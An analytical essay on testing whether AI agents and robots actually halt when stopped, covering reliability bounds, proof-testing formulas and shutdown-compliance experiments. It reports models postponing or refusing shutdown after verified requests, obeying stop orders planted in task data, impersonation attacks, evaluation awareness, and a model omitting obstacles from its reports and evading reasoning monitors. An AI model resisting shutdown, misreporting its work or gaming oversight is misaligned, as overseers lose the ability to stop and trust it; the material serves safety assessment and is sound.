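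## How much a series of successful stops proves

A halt mechanism that worked in front of a witness may still fail one time in ten. Engineers call the chance that a mechanism fails when it is needed the probability of failure on demand. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider it the right measure for a system that acts only when another system gets into a dangerous condition, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. A stop button is this kind of system, so the same measure applies to it.

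### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a halt fails with probability p on every demand, and no stop influences the next. One stop then succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n stops in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. A mechanism that fails one time in ten gets through five stops 59% of the time, so five successes hardly count against that possibility. To rule out a failure probability of p with 95% confidence, the assessor needs enough stops that a mechanism this bad would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

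(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this comes to roughly 3 divided by p.

| Claim about the halt, at 95% confidence | Stops that must all succeed |
|---|---|
| It fails less than 1 time in 20 | 59 |
| It fails less than 1 time in 100 | 299 |
| It fails less than 1 time in 1,000 | 2,995 |

An assessor usually sees far fewer stops. Three successful stops, CEN's minimum for a single test case, rule out only failure probabilities above 63%. Five, the minimum in the Lincoln procedure for farm robots, lower that limit to 45%. The full programme of thirty-six stops for the warehouse robot lowers it to 8%, but that figure is an average over twelve combinations of load, floor and manoeuvre, each tested only three times. These are upper limits, and the true probability of failure may be much lower.

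The parties also have to fix the number of stops in advance. If a provider keeps going until it has 59 clean stops in a row, a halt that fails one time in twenty will produce such a run after about 390 stops on average. An assessor who sees only the final 59 would draw the wrong conclusion, which is another reason to ask for the log of private runs.

### Repeated stops from one state

The bound treats each stop as a separate trial. The warehouse robot might stop perfectly in the aisles but never while docking at its charger, because the charging software has taken over the drives. If docking makes up 5% of its working day, its probability of failure on demand is about 5%. It would still pass 59 or even 59,000 stops if they were all in the same aisle. If the assessor instead drew 59 moments at random from the working day, the chance that none fell during docking would be just under 5%, as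 the bound requires.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model of such dependence. It adds one number to p: the probability c that a failure follows a failure. The chance of n successes in a row becomes

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − c)p / (1 − p))^(n − 1)

When c equals p, the stops are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n. When c is 1, the chance of passing every stop is 1 − p however large n is, so the whole series is no more evidence than a single stop. Values in between still weaken the evidence severely. With p at 5% and c at 90%, a mechanism passes 59 stops about 70% of the time, compared with 5% if the stops were independent.

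Software agents are especially prone to this problem because testers can restore the same saved state before every run. A language model's random choice of words adds some variety, but every run still starts from the same state.

Salako and Zhao also consider an assessor who thinks there is a small chance, say 5%, that successes tend to cluster. In the worst case consistent with that belief, confidence in the system rises at first as clean tests accumulate, then falls towards zero. A very long perfect record starts to become evidence that the tests are too easy or that the checking software misses failures. An assessor can test for the second problem by deliberately causing a stop to fail and seeing whether the software reports it.

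### A changed system and a chosen sample

The stops must also come from the same system. If a halt depends on the model's behaviour and the provider updated the model after the first 199 of 299 successful stops, only the last 100 are clearly evidence about the current version. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 1% to about 3%. Changing the prompt can have the same effect.

A repair after a failed test is a change too. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can increase unreliability without limit, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure from it. Keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the fix changed nothing is more cautious than restarting the count at zero.

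The last assumption is that test conditions resemble real ones, and a larger sample does not correct for a mismatch. Suppose one stop in ten happens on a wet floor, where the robot overruns its limit half the time. Its overall failure probability is then 5%, but a provider that tests only on dry floors could record thousands of stops without a failure. Testing in harder conditions than usual biases the result toward overstating the everyday failure rate, which makes a clean record more convincing.

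### Recent work on AI systems

Three papers from 2026 apply this kind of reasoning to AI. Each addresses a problem that also arises in halt tests, though none is about halt mechanisms.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, starts from the same bound, including the figure of 299 trials for a 1% rate, and asks how far a clean result should shift someone's belief. This depends on how differently a good and a bad system would perform. Five clean stops shift the odds by a factor of only 1.03 in favor of a halt that fails 0.5% of the time over one that fails 1% of the time. But if a bad system would fail a particular trial 90% of the time and a good one 10%, a single pass shifts the odds ninefold. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to produce the same ninefold shift when the harm rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%.

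The best single trial for the warehouse robot is therefore probably the stop with a frozen navigation computer. The assessor would learn more about the wiring from one success in that trial than from hundreds of routine stops.

A second problem is that the system may fail in ways nobody has seen yet. The provider can fix a leftover helper agent once a test has revealed it, but other kinds of process may still survive a stop. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, calculate an upper bound on the chance that the next session contains a new kind of failure. Unlike the fixed-sample calculation, this bound stays valid if testers check it after every session and stop when it is low enough. The basic method draws test tasks from the same distribution as real use. An extension allows the two to differ in a known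 way, but somebody still has to know what real use looks like.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines dangerous tasks, such as acquiring resources, that an agent can complete only by passing several steps in order. Getting round a halt could have the same structure: find a spare credential, reach another server, start a copy, and restore the schedule. Suppose testers start the agent ten times at each of four steps, and it fails all forty times. They want 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the sequence is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the results support that claim as long as the agent makes no more than 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more successful in deployment than from the prepared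 starting points, which the test does not check.

### Faults that appear between tests

So far p has been constant, but equipment also deteriorates. A contact may weld shut in March and stay that way, unnoticed, until the annual test in December. Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems, has a standard formula for this:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

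Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures that go undetected between tests, and T is the time between tests. About λT such failures occur per interval. On average, each occurs halfway through the interval and stays hidden for T/2, so the mechanism is unable to work for a fraction λT/2 of the time.

For a stop circuit with λ of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test, T is 8,760 hours and the result is 0.0088. That just meets a target of 0.01, the boundary between safety integrity levels 1 and 2 in the table from Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021). These levels grade protective functions by reliability, and level 2 is stricter.

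HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, restricts the formula to mechanisms that face at most one demand a year and no more than two per test interval. It also requires repairs to be quick compared with that interval. Someone who presses a stop button every evening in effect tests it daily, but only for faults that an ordinary stop would reveal.

The formula also assumes a perfect test. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, lecture material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, list what this means. Test conditions match those of a real demand, the test reveals every hidden failure and causes none, and repairs leave the equipment as good as new. They consider these assumptions unrealistic but sometimes close enough. When they are not, the formula needs two terms:

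average probability of failure on demand ≈ C × λT / 2 + (1 − C) × λL / 2

C is the coverage, the share of dangerous hidden failures that the test can reveal, and L is the time until an overhaul clears the rest. If the yearly test reveals 70% of them and the others stay hidden for ten years, the first term is 0.006 and the second 0.026. The total, about 0.032, is three times the target. Even daily testing would miss the target, because the second term alone exceeds it. With the same ten-year overhaul, the yearly test would need coverage above 98% to meet the target.

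HSE's example shows the same pattern. A shutdown valve that operators can close fully only once every four years has an average failure probability of 0.032. Moving it partway every three months cuts this to 0.015, but doing so every hour would cut it only to 0.014.

The coverage figure is therefore crucial and easy to overstate. For valves, Rausand and Lundteigen suggest combining handbook data on how valves fail with expert judgement about which failures a test would reveal. For an AI agent's stop path, the assessor would have to list the possible faults and judge which ones the yearly test could reveal. For instance, a test that always uses the dashboard's stop command does not check the emergency command that staff would use if the dashboard were down.

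### Why the formula suits hardware better

The rate λ makes sense for contacts, relays and brakes, which wear out or break at rates that engineers can estimate from large numbers of similar parts. After a part passes a test, engineers can reasonably treat it as sound and measure elapsed time from that test.

Software does not wear out. Its faults are there from the start, as *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains. Failures look random because inputs arrive from the environment in an unpredictable order, and some of them trigger a fault. Neither a successful test nor a year without use changes the program. New faults mostly appear when somebody changes the software, its settings or the services it depends on.

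Learned software is harder still to assess. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that even conventional programs lack the smooth behaviour that lets an engineer test a beam under a heavy load and trust it under a lighter one. A model that complies with a stop request in a long conversation may ignore a slightly different request in a short one. A failure rate measured on one mix of tasks may not apply to another, and an update can suddenly raise the rate. For the robot, an assessor can reasonably use λ for the button, the safety controller and the brakes. For any part of the stop path that depends on a model, the assessor needs a probability of failure per demand for a particular version and kind of use.

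### The limits of testing alone

Butler and Finelli asked whether tests could establish the reliability that aircraft need, such as a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing, so observing a single failure would take more than a million years with one test specimen and 114 years with 10,000. Fixing bugs during testing does not solve the problem, because the remaining bugs take longer and longer to appear.

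Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a different argument. If an observer with no prior knowledge of a program has watched it run for a time t₀ without failure, the probability that it survives a further time t is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer must already have seen a billion, unless there are strong reasons from other sources to trust the program.

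Most halt mechanisms have more modest reliability targets, and they can also be quicker to test. Butler and Finelli found that testing takes far less time for a system that receives inputs rarely but can process each test quickly. They set such systems aside because they were writing about real-time control, but a halt mechanism can be one of them. At two minutes per stop, 2,995 stops take about 100 hours. That is practical for a software agent in a copy of its working environment, but much less so for a robot, whose brakes would wear during the test.

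Repeating a test many times can mislead if the test misjudges success. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the limit on what tests can show depends on the system and the evidence available, and rejected the common reading that they had earlier set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but had also made it more important to ask whether the test equipment and the automatic check for success were trustworthy. For example, a script that counts a stop as successful whenever the dashboard displays "stopped" could record 2,995 successes even if a helper agent kept running after every stop.

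### Adding what the assessor already knows

If tests alone are not enough, the assessor can use Bayesian statistics to combine them with other evidence. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for how reliable the mechanism might be, and updates it with the test results. But few people can honestly state a complete prior. An assessor might be 90% confident that a hardwired stop circuit fails less than once in 1,000 demands, because of its simple design and its record elsewhere, but have no view on how the remaining 10% is spread across higher failure rates.

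Conservative Bayesian inference asks only for the part that the assessor can justify. It then searches all the priors consistent with that part and uses the one least favourable to the system. Suppose the assessor wants 95% confidence that the circuit fails less than once in 100 demands. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 1,000, and the other 10% just above 1 in 100, where failures are hardest to tell apart from acceptable performance. After n clean stops, the confidence is

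0.9 × 0.999^n / (0.9 × 0.999^n + 0.1 × 0.99^n)

It reaches 95% at 83 stops. The number depends heavily on the starting belief:

| Prior confidence that the halt fails less than 1 time in 1,000 | Clean stops for 95% confidence that it fails less than 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 70% | 232 |
| 50% | 326 |

With weak prior evidence, the conservative method therefore requires more stops than the 299 in the zero-failure bound. The two 95% figures also differ slightly in meaning, since the Bayesian one is a degree of belief about this mechanism, while the other limits how often a bad mechanism would pass. Witnessed stops add little when prior evidence is strong, with thirty-six of them raising the assessor's confidence from 90% to just under 93%.

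Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much the choice of prior matters for software. They ask how many demands the software must handle without failure to justify 99% confidence that it will handle the next 46 without failure too. If every failure probability from 0 to 1 is considered equally likely before testing, the answer is 4,602. An assessor who can state only how much of that prior probability falls in each of three broad ranges needs 46,861 in one example, about ten times as many. One failure raises the totals to 9,229 and 52,320. If the assessor can distinguish only two ranges, no number of successes after a single failure is enough.

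The method answers the pessimism of 1993, but only for an assessor who has good evidence before the tests begin. Salako and Zhao list earlier uses on autonomous vehicles and on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, so the method can be applied to learned software. Still, 90% confidence is much easier to defend for a hardwired circuit than for a halt that relies on a new model's cooperation.

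### What a few witnessed stops are good for

A handful of test stops is an efficient way to find gross faults. A halt that fails half the time has a 97% chance of failing at least once in five independent attempts. If someone wired the button to the wrong terminal, or forgot to give the stop service permission to revoke credentials, the halt can never work and will fail on the first attempt. A reviewer reading the design documents could miss all of these faults.

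An assessor can also use witnessed stops to check whether other evidence describes the real system. Suppose a provider has rehearsed 3,000 halts on a copy of its purchasing agent, and 99% took less than 1.4 seconds. The assessor then times five halts on the live system, at random moments. If the copy is faithful, two or more of the five will take longer than 1.4 seconds in only about one in a thousand tests. Two slow stops would therefore be good evidence that the live system differs from the copy, even if both were within the permitted time. Perhaps the live system's message queue is busier.

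Measured times and distances are more useful for this purpose than a pass or fail. If the robot's design calculations predict 1.93 m and it stops in 2.15 m, it passes, but something in the calculations is wrong. The assessor should find the error before relying on the calculations for the wet floor.

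## Experiments on whether AI agents stop when told to

If the hospital's purchasing manager clicks "stop" and the agent stops, the model may have received a request to stop and complied with it (model compliance), or the program around the model may have stopped calling it, so that its output could no longer have any effect (program-level halting). Someone watching a single demonstration cannot tell which happened. The two need separate evidence because compliance depends on how a particular model responds to a particular message, while program-level halting should work whatever the model does.

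### Asking the model or stopping the program

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) compared two ways of stopping an AI agent on the same simulated task. Partway through the task, a line of text ordering a halt appeared in the output of one of the agent's tools. In 120 trials, the model was left to decide how to respond. The six models tested stopped in 28 of these trials and took 195 further actions in total after the order to halt. In another 120 trials, the program running the agent scanned every tool result for the line and ended the session as soon as it found it, which stopped the agent every time.

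Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of the 28 voluntary stops, and no other model stopped in more than five of its 20 trials. Munirathinam points out that the program's perfect score follows from its design, since the model never gets another turn once the line appears. The trials mainly confirmed that the code worked with the output of six real models. A program like this still cannot stop work it does not control, such as a job the agent has already handed to another server.

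Agents can also notice a halt without obeying it. In an earlier experiment, Munirathinam had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models, check the health of a server. The halt arrived after the first or second command, either in the command's output or as a message in the conversation. The agents never acknowledged the halt when it was in the output and always acknowledged it when it was a message, but none of the 40 agents stopped. They typically ran two or three more commands to finish the check, then mentioned the halt in their summary if they had noticed it. Continuing does little harm when the remaining commands only read disk usage, but an agent that pays three more invoices before mentioning the halt has failed.

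Agents were more likely to decline a task than to stop one already under way. When a login notice prohibited access, four models withdrew in 66 of 80 trials. A provider that shows its agent withdrawing from a forbidden system has therefore not shown that the agent will halt mid-task.

A cooperative model is not enough either if the program has no way to stop. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of working agents with email accounts, file access and a chat server. Under pressure from one researcher, an agent announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding. It still replied each time somebody addressed it, because it had no way to ignore messages or halt its own processing.

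### How ShutdownMod tests compliance

Munirathinam used small samples and mostly old models. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of newer models. Earlier experiments, including one by Schlatter and colleagues, found that some leading models resist shutdown when they have unfinished work. But most such experiments use a few purpose-built scenarios. These may not represent other kinds of work, and a model may have encountered them in training.

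ShutdownMod instead builds its tests from recorded sessions of agents doing ordinary work. The researchers cut a session off at a chosen point, insert a request to stop, and give the shortened history to a model as though the session were still going on. Then they record the model's response. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (faults to fix in real software projects), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and SWE-chat (recorded sessions between developers and a coding agent).

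Each of seven models received six different requests at ten points in every session, for a total of 63,000 planned trials. All six requests told the agent to stop immediately. One gave no reason, and the others cited an emergency halt by a human overseer, an incident on a live system, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, or a nearly exhausted budget for processing text.

An agent might reasonably ignore such a message if it suspects a prompt injection, meaning an instruction that an outsider has slipped into its input. Biyani and colleagues therefore gave the agents a way to check who sent the message. A controller signed each request with a secret cryptographic key, and the agent's instructions contained the fingerprint of the matching public key. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask the controller to verify the signature. An agent that stopped without checking also counted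 as compliant.

### What the seven models did

Biyani and colleagues classed a response as non-compliant if the model postponed stopping, refused to stop, or issued more commands for its task. This happened in 0.8% of responses on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, but its rate on SWE-bench was only 0.9%. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings.

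These rates leave out a second kind of failure, in which the reply was empty or malformed and contained neither a stop nor further work. Such replies counted as neither compliant nor non-compliant. The share of responses that registered a stop was 96.8% on SWE-bench, 90.3% on Terminal-Bench and 96.7% on SWE-chat. Separating garbled replies from resistance makes sense in a study of resistance, but an assessor has less reason to do so, because a halt that relies on the model to choose "stop" correctly has failed if the reply is unusable.

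Fable 5 had no non-compliant responses in 3,000 trials on Terminal-Bench, but about 180 of its replies registered no decision. The trials also come from only 50 tasks, so they don't support the 0.1% upper limit on the non-compliance rate that the zero-failure bound would give for 3,000 independent trials. If all responses to the same task had the same outcome, there would in effect be only 50 trials, and the limit would be about 6%. The correct limit is somewhere between 0.1% and 6%.

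### Removing the signature check

Biyani and colleagues also sent the six requests as plain text, with no signature or other way to verify them. They tested this version on the two benchmarks, interrupting each task once per request. Non-compliance rose for every model on at least one benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5's non-compliance rate rose from 0% to 23.0%.

The two versions scored silence differently, however. Without the signature check, any reply that registered no decision counted as non-compliant, so the rise is partly a matter of scoring. Registered stops give a fairer comparison:

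| Model on Terminal-Bench 2 | Non-compliant, with check | Non-compliant, without check | Registered a stop, with check | Registered a stop, without check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 73.9% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 71.5% | 93.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 94.1% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 98.8% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 99.4% | 92.7% |
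| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 93.9% | 77.0% |

Fable 5's registered stops fell by 17 percentage points without the check. About half of its failures in that condition were on the budget warning, which it failed to obey in 35 of 50 trials. It failed to obey the overseer's emergency halt in only two of 50. DeepSeek stopped more often without the check, possibly because the signature protocol gave it more ways to produce an invalid reply.

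### Agents that verified the request and carried on

Agents did not always stop when a stop request had a valid signature. On SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the controller had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one benchmark trial, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown, then postponed it because it had completed its fix but not yet submitted it.

The 61% figure is less serious than it may appear because the agents checked the signature in most SWE-chat trials. Non-compliance was generally lower after a successful check than without one. On Terminal-Bench, for example, Qwen's non-compliance rate was 1.8% after a successful check and 28.7% without one. Checking may not have caused the difference, since the model chose when to check and may have done so mainly when it was already likely to stop.

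Some of the failures also look more like mistakes than resistance. Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to classify the agents' explanations. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses with a usable label, the agent accepted the order in words but selected "postpone" instead of "stop". In about a quarter, the agent put its task first. These labels describe what the agents wrote, which may not be what caused the behaviour. The agent would still be running whether the failure was a mistake or resistance, so an assessor should rely on the action the program recorded and disregard any polite acknowledgement.

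### How the task, wording and moment change the result

The request that agents disobeyed most often varied by setting. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop, but only 1.0% of those that said someone had cancelled the task. The budget warning sometimes had the opposite of its intended effect. Kimi responded to it by writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

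The timing of the request also mattered, but not in a consistent direction. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's non-compliance rose from 1.6% in the first tenth of the session to 6.1% in the last. Qwen's on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it described fewer of the later requests as suspicious. On SWE-chat, the average hardly changed. An assessor who stopped each agent only once, early in its work, would have misjudged at least one of these models.

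Results for one model also transfer poorly to other models from the same company. In a smaller trial of 19 models, which used a plain stop request without a signature, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed to stop on 44% of 50 SWE-bench tasks, while its Opus 5 stopped on all of them. A deployer who switches to a cheaper model from the same company cannot assume it will stop as reliably.

What a deployer adds to an agent's standing instructions can have a similar effect. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests a related ability, stopping without being told to when the conditions for continuing an analysis have failed. By default, GPT-6 Astra stopped in 23% of the cases in which it should have. When the brief said that a justified stop counted as completing the task, this rose to 79%, but the share of cases in which it correctly carried on fell from 82% to 67%. With the same permission, 12 of the 13 agents tested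 still stopped in fewer than half of the cases that called for it.

### Responses are not halted systems

ShutdownMod did not halt any working system. Biyani and colleagues gave the benchmark histories directly to the models and executed none of the commands the models returned. They resumed the SWE-chat sessions in Claude Code, a real coding tool, but blocked the agent's attempts to continue its task. A "stop" in the data is a reply that the controller recorded. They note that it does not show a lasting shutdown of any process.

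The study therefore provides little evidence on most of the seven claims. It covered only software tasks and did not measure how long a halt takes, whether helper agents stop too, what state the work is left in, or whether the agent stays stopped. Its evidence is most useful where stopping depends on the model, as when a provider implements "stop" by adding a message to the conversation and waiting for the agent to finish. The assessor can then use figures like these to ask how often that message fails. If the stop command ends the program instead, the model's compliance rate matters much less.

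### Stopping for the wrong person

An agent also has to keep working when someone without authority tells it to stop. Biyani and colleagues planted the overseer's halt request inside data that the agent read during Terminal-Bench tasks, such as a spreadsheet file, a piece of code or a database result. In these trials, stopping was the failure. The agents had no signature check, so the fairest comparison is with the same message, also unsigned, at the end of the terminal output, where the study placed its genuine requests:

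| Model | Stopped for the genuine request | Stopped for the planted request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 of 50 | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 50 of 50 | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 50 of 50 | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 50 of 50 | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 of 50 | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 48 of 50 | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 41 of 50 | 0 of 32 |

Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents with no way to check a request face a tradeoff between obeying genuine requests and resisting planted ones. Across all six requests, the models that were easiest to stop tended to be the easiest to fool. The tradeoff looks less strict when the wording is held constant, because Fable 5 then obeyed nearly every genuine request and almost no planted ones. But it could tell them apart only by where the text appeared and what surrounded it, and an attacker who can write where real requests arrive would remove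 that clue. The samples are also small. Even Qwen, which obeyed none of 32 planted requests, could have a failure rate as high as 9%.

It is unclear how much a signature check would help against forgeries, because the planted requests were unsigned and the signed requests were all genuine. A check also protects only agents that use it. GPT-5.6-Sol stopped in nearly all of its Terminal-Bench trials but verified the signature in only 7% of them, so a forged message that only claimed to be signed might well have stopped it too.

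Whether obeying a halt message counts as a success depends on who sent it. In one of Munirathinam's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed a legitimate halt in a tool's output in 16 of 20 trials, which counted as good behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed by obeying text planted in task data at almost the same rate. Munirathinam's program would do worse than either model against a forged halt. As described, it ends the session whenever the halt line appears, and the line's format is public, so anyone able to put it in a file that the agent reads could stop the agent every time.

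*Agents of Chaos* describes the case Perez cites, in which a stranger shut down an agent by copying its owner's display name. When he first changed his name, in a channel where he had been asking for confidential information, the agent compared permanent user numbers and refused. He then opened a private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange, and it accepted the name and did as he asked. A test in the first channel alone would have missed this failure.

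False stops can also come from other agents. Shapira and colleagues describe a researcher who persuaded an agent to adopt rules stored in a document he could edit. He later added a "security test day" that called for the agent to make other agents shut down, and it emailed one of them to try to do so. The email came from a real colleague's account, so checking the sender's identity would not have exposed the false stop.

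### Testing authority in both directions

An agent that tries to verify a request can still ask the wrong person. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) cites two more incidents from the same study. In one, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both answers came from the non-owner who had requested it. In the other, two agents rightly distrusted an email, but then checked with the owner through the account that an attacker might have taken over. The agent has to check through a channel that the person making the request does not control.

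To test the hospital's purchasing agent, an assessor could first ask the purchasing manager to stop it, once from her usual screen and once from a new session on another computer. Next, a colleague without the authority to stop the agent could use her display name and try to stop it in a new conversation. Finally, the assessor could add a line to a supplier's invoice saying that management has suspended all purchasing. The agent should stop in the first two trials and keep working in the last two, although it would be sensible for it to report those attempts.

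How to weigh missed stops against false stops depends on the hazard. A false stop that delays an order of printer paper does almost no harm, so the hospital could accept many of them to avoid missing one genuine stop. If the agent orders blood products, a stranger who can halt it at will is dangerous. The deployer should set a separate limit for each error before the test, since a single "compliance rate" can obscure a high rate of either error.

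The problem is simpler when the stop command is sent outside the conversation. A login system can then check the manager's identity without relying on the model's judgment, and the agent's instructions can tell it to treat any stop request in an invoice or email as ordinary text. The assessor still needs to test the agent with an invoice containing a planted stop request, because the agent may obey the request anyway.

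### When the model recognises the test

All of these experiments assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. That assumption fails if the model recognises the test and changes its behaviour, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported an unusually explicit example, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers that it thought they were testing it and that it would prefer them to be honest about it.

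OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates this from "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. In a halt test, a model would be oversight gaming if it stopped promptly because an examiner seemed to be watching. The system card also cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

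Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, appears to be growing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the evaluation company Apollo Research cited Claude Opus 4.6's evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the aims its developers intend. An assessor faces much the same problem in a halt test that depends on the model.

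Reading the model's written reasoning is only a partial remedy. A research note from OpenAI warns that metagaming may stop appearing there as training proceeds. The critical essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that this may already be happening. GPT-6 Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the runs of one contrived test, and the essay suggests that it may also recognise other tests without mentioning it. This is an inference, because the absence of such reasoning doesn't show whether the model recognised the test or took it for real work.

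A witnessed test gives the model many clues that it is being tested. The purchasing agent may have access to the inbox in which the hospital and the assessor arranged the date. On the day of the test, it encounters a supplier with no order history, an unusually convenient set of jobs, and a stop request in the middle of a quiet morning.

Biyani and colleagues tried to measure how easily their tests could be recognized as tests. Two other AI models read the transcripts and estimated the probability that each came from an evaluation. With the stop request and response included, the estimates averaged 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Transcripts of genuine use, from a separate collection, averaged 0.81, so the two models rated the SWE-chat tests, which were built on real developers' sessions, no more likely to be evaluations than real use.

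The stop request was a strong clue. The SWE-chat histories averaged only 0.43 before it appeared. Scores were lower when the request came late in a session (0.74) than when it came early (0.85), perhaps because the judges had seen more ordinary work by then. The scores are the judges' impressions and do not show whether the agents under test recognised anything.

They also do not show that awareness improved the results. If awareness strongly increased compliance, we might expect the most compliance in the most recognisable tests, but Terminal-Bench had the highest recognisability scores and the most non-compliance. The settings also differed in their tasks, interfaces and scoring rules, so this comparison cannot settle the question.

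An assessor can at least remove the clues that are easier to hide. The hospital can keep all correspondence about the test out of systems that the agent can read, and give the dummy supplier a plausible history. The stop request can come late in a real working session, in the staff's usual words. If the hospital also halts the agent at irregular times for ordinary reasons, such as maintenance, a stop request on the day of the test will not be unusual.

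### What changes when the halt bypasses the model

When a halt does not need the model's cooperation, the test result depends much less on whether the model recognizes that it is being tested. If an administrator revokes the agent's credentials, they stop working whether or not the model has guessed that an assessor is present. A test of such a halt can therefore support conclusions about real use that a test of whether the model obeys a stop instruction cannot.

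The agent's actions before the halt may still affect the test result. An agent can start jobs, delegate work and save instructions for later, and it may do less of this than usual if it recognises a test. The search for leftover processes would then find fewer of them than staff would face in a real halt. Planted jobs partly make up for this, because they are present regardless of what the agent starts.

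The model can also influence whether anyone decides to stop it. ShutdownMod begins when the request arrives, and Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would score as fully compliant. An agent could also avoid a request less dramatically, by concealing problems. In the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, and better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's own safeguards for internal use of GPT-6 Astra include monitoring that alerts people who can stop the work. Even a reliable stop command is of little use if the alert never comes, so the information that prompts a halt should include records that the agent does not write, such as the supplier's order book.

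Bypassing the model with an abrupt cut can leave a payment half made or a record half changed. Munirathinam suggests first asking the model to stop in an orderly way, while relying on the program for the actual stop. The purchasing agent might get ten seconds to complete or cancel its current order before the program cuts its access, which takes another two seconds. The assessor should test this arrangement with an agent that ignores the request, and check that the halt is complete within twelve seconds. The assessor should also check the state of the half-finished order, since the safe state has to hold even when the orderly step fails.

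## When a live witnessed test is not feasible, and how it can be reduced

A provider that tells an assessor a live halt test isn't feasible could mean that the test is impossible, unsafe, costly or only inconvenient. These reasons are easy to confuse, but they call for different responses.

### Impossible, unsafe, costly or inconvenient

Chemical plants have long experience with safety equipment that is hard to test. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance for plant inspectors, gives five reasons why tests miss faults. Testing destroys some parts, such as the canisters that release powder to suppress an explosion. Some tests would expose workers to dangerous pressure or toxic material. Staff cannot test some parts in the usual way while the plant is running, some faults have no direct test, and sometimes the test method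 is too weak to detect the fault.

A live test is impossible for the canister and for faults that can't be tested directly, although operators could at least fire another canister from the same batch. Toxic exposure makes a test unsafe. The third reason, that the plant is running, is often about cost, because most running plants can be stopped at some expense. A weak test method doesn't rule out a live test, because operators can improve the method.

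An assessor can justify going without a live test of any part that is impossible or dangerous to test live. Cost usually justifies only a smaller or later test, and inconvenience justifies a different date. Suppose an unplanned stop costs a factory €200,000, and the factory closes for maintenance in five months anyway. The assessor could accept a partial test now and a full one during the closure, provided that five months of uncertainty is tolerable for that hazard. Cost alone could justify skipping the live test if a failed halt would do little harm, as with a tool that drafts marketing copy.

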